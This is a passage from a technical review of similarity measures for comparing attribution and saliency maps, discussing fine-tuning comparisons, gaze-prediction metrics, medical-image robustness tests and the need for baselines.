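The same 3-billion-parameter model was trained in three ways. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. LoRA trains only a small set of added weights, and QLoRA does the same but stores the original weights at lower precision. The table shows the average cosine similarity between the models' word scores. The size comparison used QLoRA throughout.

| Models compared | Cosine similarity | Regulations |
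|---|---|---|
| QLoRA and LoRA | 0.451 | 79 |
| QLoRA and full fine-tuning | 0.288 | 79 |
| LoRA and full fine-tuning | 0.293 | 79 |
| 3 billion and 7 billion parameters | 0.355 | 15 |
| 3 billion and 22 billion parameters | 0.156 | 15 |
| 7 billion and 22 billion parameters | 0.208 | 15 |

The two LoRA variants were significantly more alike than either was to the fully fine-tuned model. Shi and colleagues also observed that full fine-tuning concentrated importance on a few words, while the LoRA variants spread it out. This difference alone can lower the cosine similarity. Suppose one model gives a score of 1 to a single word in a 20-word rule and 0 to the others, while a second model gives 1 to the same word and 0.5 to each of the others. The models agree on the most important word, so their top-1 intersection is perfect, but their cosine similarity is only 0.42.

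The comparison of sizes is weaker because the models differ in more than size. The smallest was a Llama and the other two were Mistral models. Both comparisons also lack a baseline, which would be the similarity between two models trained in the same way from different random seeds. Without it, we can't tell whether 0.29 is unusually low.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) used cosine similarity for a different purpose in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*: to test whether a language model's description of its own preferences draws on the same mechanism as its choices. They trained models to choose between products on behalf of fictional characters, without ever telling the models the characters' preferences, such as how much a character cares about noise or price. They then asked the models to report the weights the models had used, and called a model faithful if its reports matched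 the weights inferred from its choices.

The researchers attributed changes in output to parts of the model rather than to words. They gradually switched on the small set of added weights that held a character's preferences, and divided the resulting change in output among the components. They did this once for choosing and once for reporting, then computed the cosine similarity between the two sets of scores. The similarity averaged 0.34 for 32 faithful models and 0.08 for 32 unfaithful ones, and the 95% interval for the difference was 0.16 to 0.36.

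An experiment that doesn't rely on cosine similarity supports the result. Atkinson and colleagues ranked the weight matrices by their importance for one task, switched on only the highest-ranked ones and tested the model on the other task. Faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same share of the full effect.

However, the size of the gap depends on the number of integration steps used in the attribution method. It was between 0.06 and 0.10 with one to three steps, and between 0.26 and 0.31 with four to seven. The standard deviations, 0.26 for faithful models and 0.10 for unfaithful ones, are also large enough for the groups to overlap, so the score can't reliably classify an individual model.

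The gap could also reflect something else that changed between the early and late stages of training, because all the faithful models were built on a late stage of one training run and all the unfaithful ones on an early stage. Within a single early-stage model, the correlation between similarity and faithfulness across 100 characters was only 0.20, with an interval of 0.01 to 0.38.

### What would distance mean without a grid?

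Cosine similarity treats every word or component as unrelated to every other. A Wasserstein distance could count two maps as similar when they give importance to closely related items, but someone would first have to define the ground distance, which is the distance between individual items. It should be small only when moving importance from one item to the other barely changes the explanation.

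The distance between two words in a text doesn't reliably show how closely related they are. One of the regulations in the study by Shi and colleagues has a heading about minimum headroom, followed by a rule that the headroom "shall not be less than 2.2 metres". The two uses of "headroom" are 14 words apart, while "not" is four words from "2.2". A distance based on position would therefore count moving importance from one "headroom" to the other as a larger change than moving it from "not" to "2.2".

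Distances between word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a model, would handle the two copies better. But "minimum" and "maximum" occur in similar sentences, so they may have similar embeddings, even though swapping them reverses a building rule. Different models also have different embeddings, but comparing two maps requires the same ground distance for both.

Another option is to test whether one word can stand in for the other. If deleting either copy of "headroom" has little effect but deleting both has a large one, the copies are interchangeable and the distance between them should be small. This fits the purpose better, but it requires a test for every pair of words. The resulting distances can also differ between models, and they might not satisfy the triangle inequality, in which case the Wasserstein distance wouldn't be a metric.

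The number of layers between two network components could serve as the ground distance. In the faithful models of Atkinson and colleagues, importance peaked at layer 38 for both choosing and reporting. In the unfaithful ones, it peaked at layer 49 for choosing and layer 38 for reporting. A Wasserstein distance would reflect this 11-layer gap. But it would be zero for two tasks that used entirely different components of layer 38, so it could show that the tasks use the same depth, but not that they use the same mechanism.

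Genes allow a more natural distance, such as how weakly their activity correlates across patients. Replacing one gene with a near-duplicate would then count as a small change. That is reasonable for asking whether two models use the same biological signal, but Bensmail is concerned that different genes end up in the published list, and this distance would hide that difference.

### Three reasons for a low score

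Two models' maps can get a low similarity score because the models use different evidence, because the attribution methods distribute scores differently, or because the measure is sensitive to unimportant differences between the maps.

| Possible cause | Control comparison | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The measure | Score the same maps with a second measure, after bringing them to the same resolution | The order of the pairs changes |
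| Attribution style | Apply two attribution methods to one model | The two maps differ as much as the maps of the two models |
| Different evidence | Remove or change a part of the input that only one map highlights | Only that model's output changes much |

The choice of attribution method can affect the scores much more than the choice of metric. Bang and colleagues compared the maps of 195 ImageNet classifiers with boxes that people had drawn around the objects. Two metrics, intersection over union and the pointing game, ranked the classifiers almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90. But intersection over union ranged from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM. With plain gradients, transformers scored lower than convolutional networks. Bang and colleagues warn against comparing the two kinds of network directly, because the transformers' gradient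 maps often break up into rectangular patches.

The X-ray results of Stefani and colleagues have the same problem. Switching from Grad-CAM to Score-CAM on the same ResNet raises the chi-square similarity to gaze by 0.47, while the ResNet with Grad-CAM and the transformer differ by only 0.18. Using one method that works on both architectures, such as covering parts of the image and recording the change in output, would remove much of this ambiguity.

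Only the third control tests what the models use. Bang and colleagues demonstrated it by adding a small coloured square to images of handwritten digits. The colour indicated the digit in one network's training images and was random in the other's. Both networks were at least 98% accurate on images where the colour indicated the digit. When the colours were randomised, the first network's accuracy fell to 46% and the second's stayed at 98%. The gradient maps reflected this difference, with the highest point inside the square in 94% of images for the first network and in none for the second.

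Explanations can also differ because of the inputs if researchers explain each model on its own test data. Bensmail encountered this problem when refitting a published set of cancer markers on 20 resamples of the patients. No refit contained more than 23 of the 50 genes in the averaged list. To find out why, Bensmail compared explanations from one model on two separate groups of patients, two models on the same patients, and two models on separate groups, always with equal numbers of patients. The two models' explanations still differed when the patients were the same, so the disagreement came from the models.

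## How can a similarity measure be tested before it is trusted?

Researchers can test a similarity measure on maps whose relationship they already know. For example, a distance meant to reflect position should keep growing as a highlight in one map moves away from the matching highlight in the other. Published tests of this kind are few and easy to pass, and the existing measures predict only moderately well which maps people find similar. Even a well-tested measure needs baselines, because the same score can mean near-perfect agreement in one study and almost none in another.

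### Moving a spot and adding noise

Before comparing networks, Fel and colleagues ran two tests on distances built from W₁, SSIM, Spearman correlation, L1, L2 and the Dice coefficient. The Dice coefficient is twice the number of pixels that two regions share, divided by the sum of their sizes.

The first test started with a spot in a left corner of a 32-by-32-pixel image. The researchers made 100 versions of the image in which the spot approached the right corner, and measured the distance from the first image to each version. The distance grew steadily under every measure, so all the measures passed.

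That is surprising for pixel-wise distances, which stop growing once two compact spots no longer overlap. A filled square 5 pixels wide can slide 27 pixels along the top edge, but L1 and L2 stay constant after the first 5. For them to grow over the square's full range of movement, it would have to be at least 16 pixels wide, half the width of the image.

With a 16-pixel square, however, the distance that Fel and colleagues eventually chose, 1 minus the absolute value of the Spearman correlation, would fail. As the square moves away, the correlation reaches 0 after 12 pixels and then turns negative, ending at −0.33. Because of the absolute value, the distance rises to 1 and then falls to 0.67 while the square is still moving away.

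A spot with soft edges makes the test easier to pass. If the spot is a Gaussian blob with a standard deviation of 2 pixels, L2 reaches 99% of its maximum once the spot has moved 8 pixels, and after that it grows too little to be useful.

The paper doesn't give the width of the spot. It also says the images were made by "interpolating", and the figure's caption mentions both a moving point and interpolations between two images. If the spot faded in one corner while a second spot appeared in the other corner, L1 and L2 would grow steadily wherever the second spot was, so the test would show nothing about spatial distance. A stricter test would slide a small, sharp-edged spot and require the measured distance to keep growing after the spot no longer overlaps its starting position.

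An even simpler check is to shuffle the pixels of both maps in the same way, as described earlier. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) applies the same idea to measures of a single map. Shuffling the pixels leaves entropy unchanged, whereas it changes the value of a noise measure that compares neighbouring pixels.

In their second test, Fel and colleagues added increasingly strong random noise to an image, repeating each level 50 times. Again all the distances grew, though SSIM and L2 varied more. The Dice coefficient was unstable for small regions. A one-pixel difference between two regions lowers it from 1 to 0.75 if each region has 4 pixels, but only to 0.9975 if each has 400.

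The Wasserstein distance passed both tests but required a lot of computation. Comparing each CIFAR-10 image's map from one network with its maps from four others takes 240,000 comparisons per attribution method. Fel and colleagues therefore kept Spearman correlation, in line with earlier work. Every candidate passed their tests, so the results didn't show that Spearman correlation was better than the others.

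Fel and colleagues also tested their final scores, MeGe and ReCo, on 175 networks. They damaged some by adding noise to 5%, 10% or 30% of the layers, and trained others with the same shares of wrong labels. Both scores fell as the damage increased, and every attribution method did better than a control that returned random maps. They call this test necessary but not sufficient. One reason for caution is that damaged networks may simply produce noisier maps, which also lowers a rank correlation.

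### Misses, false alarms, blur and central bias

Bylinskii and colleagues tested eight measures on gaze maps more thoroughly, by varying one kind of error at a time. To compare measures with different ranges, they expressed each loss as a percentage:

loss = (best score − observed score) / (best score − chance score)

The best score is an estimate of how well an unlimited number of observers would predict where other people look, and the chance score is that of a uniform map. A loss above 100% is therefore worse than the result for a uniform map. The table shows the loss in the pixel-removal test described earlier, for three shares of the above-average pixels. AUC is the probability that a point where someone looked scores higher than a point where no one did.

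| Measure | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth mover's distance | 2% | 3% | 17% |
| Pearson correlation | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| AUC | 17% | 36% | 60% |
| Histogram intersection | 33% | 61% | 82% |
| KL divergence | 122% | 270% | 391% |

The earth mover's distance gives a small penalty for omissions only when they are scattered. If a map misses a whole highlight far from the others, the penalty is large. The penalty for false positives also grows with their distance from the places where people looked. Faint false positives have little effect on AUC, since they rarely rank above the true highlights.

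Histogram intersection and Pearson correlation both penalise misses more than false alarms, and differ only in degree. Bylinskii and colleagues say this of histogram intersection, but they say that Pearson correlation treats the two errors equally. Suppose the true map is an evenly filled region in a large image. A prediction that misses half the region gets a histogram intersection of 0.5 and a Pearson correlation of about 0.71. A prediction that covers the whole region plus a false area half its size gets 0.67 and 0.82. The measures are symmetric only in the sense that swapping the two maps doesn't change the score.

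A difference in blur can lower a similarity score even when two maps highlight the same place. Histogram intersection was the most sensitive to blur, reaching its maximum only when both maps were equally blurred. Two round Gaussian highlights with the same centre and standard deviations of 10 and 20 pixels have a histogram intersection of 0.53 and a Pearson correlation of 0.80. Their W₁ distance is 12.5 pixels, the same as if the highlight had moved 12.5 pixels without changing width. All three measures will therefore show a difference between Grad-CAM and a finer method, even if both highlight the same spot.

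Central bias affects most of the measures. A fixed blob in the centre had an AUC of 0.78, almost as high as the 0.80 for one real observer. A variant called shuffled AUC uses places where people looked in *other* photographs as its comparison points. This lowered the blob's score to 0.51, about chance, and the observer's to 0.64. However, a correct highlight in the centre also adds little to the shuffled AUC score. To avoid penalising a model for this, Kümmerer and colleagues convert its predictions to suit each measure. For shuffled AUC, they divide the predicted distribution by the central bias.

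The advice of Bylinskii and colleagues depends on the purpose:

- For a general benchmark, they recommend Pearson correlation or a close relative that averages the standardised scores at the points where people looked.
- For finding targets that must not be missed, they suggest AUC, KL divergence or information gain, which measures how much better a map predicts gaze than a central blob does.
- For cropping or compressing images, where it matters *how much* more important one region is than another, they suggest histogram intersection or the relative of Pearson correlation.
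- The earth mover's distance may be useful if a prediction can be slightly out of place.

This advice doesn't transfer directly to attribution maps. The researchers blurred the gaze maps with a standard deviation of about 35 pixels, and gaze maps have no negative scores. KL divergence is a particularly poor choice for Grad-CAM because its maps often contain large empty areas.

### Do the measures agree with people?

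*Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments* (2018) tested ten measures against human judgements of which of two gaze-prediction maps looked more like the true map. Shuffled AUC did best, predicting 72.8% of the choices, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper adds that a measure with low accuracy can still be suitable for evaluating models, since it can complement what people see.

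Human judgements also depend on how the maps are drawn. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) reports that visual design affected people's answers when they judged whether a map matched an object in an image. A similarity measure uses the maps' values, which stay the same when the colour scheme changes, so it can't match human judgements under every scheme.

Al-Ghetaa's (2024) master's thesis at York University, *Probing Human Visual Strategies Using Explainability Methods for Artificial Neural Networks*, tested measures without asking people about similarity. It used ten attribution methods to explain a ResNet-50's output for 200 photographs. For each pair of methods, it defines sharpness as the share of photographs for which the two methods' maps were closer than the average pair of maps from different photographs. If the maps were unrelated to the photographs,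 sharpness would be around 0.5.

The average sharpness was 0.679 for the maps and 0.986 for photographs masked with them. To mask each photograph, Al-Ghetaa kept the original pixels where the map's scores were in the top half and made the rest grey. Al-Ghetaa takes the difference as a reason to compare masked photographs instead of maps.

But random masks would probably give nearly the same sharpness. If two random masks each keep half the pixels of one photograph, about a quarter of the pixels appear in both masked images and match exactly. The expected squared L2 distance is about twice as large when the masks are applied to two different photographs of similar contrast. The high sharpness may therefore come from the shared photograph rather than from agreement between the two explanations.

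The thesis also compares five simple measures with LPIPS, which compares images by the activations they produce in a neural network. The simple measures had higher sharpness on average until the masks kept only about the top 20% of pixels, after which LPIPS had higher sharpness. Two of the five, L2 and root mean square error, differ only by a constant factor and always have the same sharpness, so the average counts that measure twice.

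In the human experiment, 100 people saw masked photographs for a tenth of a second and chose which of two objects they had seen. Al-Ghetaa then checked whether the same images were difficult for people and networks. The highest correlation was 0.45, for VGG-16 with SmoothGrad. The experiment tests whether the highlighted pixels help people recognise objects, not whether two maps look alike.

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) ran a closer test of similarity in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*. They asked people to guess which of two classes a network had chosen for each of 89 images, with or without a saliency map. Other participants outlined the regions they thought would matter for each class. Their theory is that people compare the network's map with the one they would have drawn for each class, and favour the class with the better match.

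The predictions based on cosine similarity correlated at 0.86 with people's actual answers. Some of that correlation comes from what people guess without a map, which the theory uses as its starting point. Adding the map comparison reduced the mean squared error by 0.014. Replacing cosine similarity with L1 made that reduction 0.005 smaller (95% interval 0.001 to 0.010).

Yang and colleagues conclude that cosine similarity is psychologically more natural than a pixel-based distance. However, their cosine similarity also compares the maps pixel by pixel, and neither formula depends on how far apart pixels are. Cosine similarity may do better because it is unaffected by the overall strength of a map. The experiment didn't include a Wasserstein distance, so it can't show whether people judge maps to be more similar when their highlighted regions are close together but don't overlap.

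### A tolerant measure for medical images

Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues propose Convolution Density Agreement in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, and say it captures high-level semantic differences between explanations. The measure replaces each score in each map with the average over a 3-by-3 window, divides each map by its total, and subtracts the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two resulting maps from 1. It is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps with no overlap.

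They used it to test whether explanations of skin, retina and chest images stay similar when the input changes slightly. The table shows results for skin images altered either by an attack intended to change the map but not the predicted class, or by JPEG compression.

| Change and network | Method | Agreement | SSIM | L2 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, VGG16 | Gradient saliency | 0.70 | 0.33 | 15.8 |
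| Attack, VGG16 | SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.84 | 5.2 |
| JPEG, ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM++ | 0.83 | 0.78 | 25.9 |
| JPEG, ResNet-50 | SmoothGrad | 0.77 | 0.61 | 9.6 |

Under attack, gradient saliency does slightly better than SmoothGrad by the new measure, but SmoothGrad does much better by SSIM and L2. Under compression, gradient saliency does better by both the new measure and SSIM, and SmoothGrad does better only by L2. Repetto and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the kind of robustness one wants, and recommend agreement where spatial relationships matter.

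The measure tolerates only very small shifts, though. If a highlight is a single pixel, agreement is 0.67 after a shift of one pixel, 0.33 after two, and 0 after three or more. In these 224-pixel-wide images, a miss of 3 pixels therefore counts as much as a miss of 200. The formula also doesn't use the image's content, so "semantic" is a misleading description.

The moderately high values for gradient saliency are also weak evidence of stability, because unrelated noise can score about as high. Suppose two maps contain unrelated, normally distributed noise, and only the positive scores are kept, as Repetto and colleagues do. After the 3-by-3 averaging, both maps are fairly even, and their agreement is about 0.92. If the program used the square root of the divergence instead, the agreement would be between 0.72 and 0.76, close to what gradient saliency scored. Real gradient maps are less even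 than this noise, so their baseline will differ, but a score of 0.70 can't count as agreement until it is compared with one.

### Three baselines

**Random maps** show what score the measure gives when maps match only by chance. They should be as smooth as the real maps and processed the same way, since both affect how often chance matches occur.

Maps of unrelated images, made with the same method and model, also share whatever the method highlights in every image, such as the centre or the borders, so the baseline similarity between them is usually higher.

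**Comparing two runs of the same method** gives a realistic upper limit for the similarity score. LIME and RISE rely on random sampling, so changing the random seed is enough to produce a second run. Plain gradients give the same map every time, so the useful comparison is between two copies of the model trained from different seeds. For gaze, the equivalent is comparing one person's map with other people's.

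A correlation of 0.4 between two models' maps cannot be interpreted without these baselines. Suppose each map is the sum of three uncorrelated patterns: a layout common to all the maps, the evidence in that image, and noise. If the maps have equal variance, the Pearson correlation between two of them is the share of variance they have in common.

| | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance due to the common layout | 5% | 38% |
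| Variance due to evidence in the image | 40% | 52% |
| Variance due to noise | 55% | 10% |
| Correlation between maps of unrelated images | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Correlation between two runs of one model | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Correlation between the two models | **0.40** | **0.40** |

In study A, the models share 35 of the 40 percentage points that come from evidence, so they agree almost as much as is possible given the noise. In study B, they share 2 of the 52 points, and nearly all of the correlation comes from the layout.

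Real data can be just as ambiguous. In the gaze data of Bylinskii and colleagues, a correlation of 0.4 is well above the 0.20 for an unrelated photograph and not far below the 0.53 for a real observer, but it is only slightly above the 0.38 for a fixed blob in the centre. How good 0.4 looks depends on the comparison, so it makes sense to report all three.

With enough images, a researcher can also check individual scores. If the measure rates two maps of the same image as more similar than each of 99 mismatched pairs, the chance of that happening with unrelated maps is 1 in 100. This check works for any measure, including distances whose size has no obvious meaning.

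Leaving out a suspect measure is a weaker safeguard. *Playing the network backward* omits SSIM from its randomisation test because its scores can stay deceptively high, and reports Spearman correlation and HOG similarity instead. But structure in the input can also keep Spearman correlation high, so the test still needs the comparison between random networks described earlier.

### Choosing a measure

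The table suggests a starting point for common questions. W₁ and W₂ only suit questions for which non-negative, normalised maps are acceptable.

| Question | What the measure should ignore | Suitable measure | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two attribution methods agree on an image? | Value scaling | Spearman correlation, at the same resolution | The two methods' maps of different images |
| Does a map survive faint noise in the input? | Value scaling; shifts of a few pixels should count little | W₁ | Maps of unrelated images |
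| Does a map follow a known shift or rotation? | Only that shift or rotation | W₁ after reversing it | A method that always returns a central blob |
| Do two models use the same part of a photograph? | Value scaling, but not position | Pearson correlation and W₁ | Two training runs of one model |
| Do two highlights have the same shape? | Position, size and perhaps rotation | W₂ after alignment, with the shift reported separately | Highlights from unrelated images |
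| Does a model's map match human gaze? | Value scaling | Pearson correlation | A central blob and another person's gaze |
| Do two explanations of a table row agree? | Value scaling and the order of the columns | Spearman correlation or top-*k* intersection | Random rankings and a second run |
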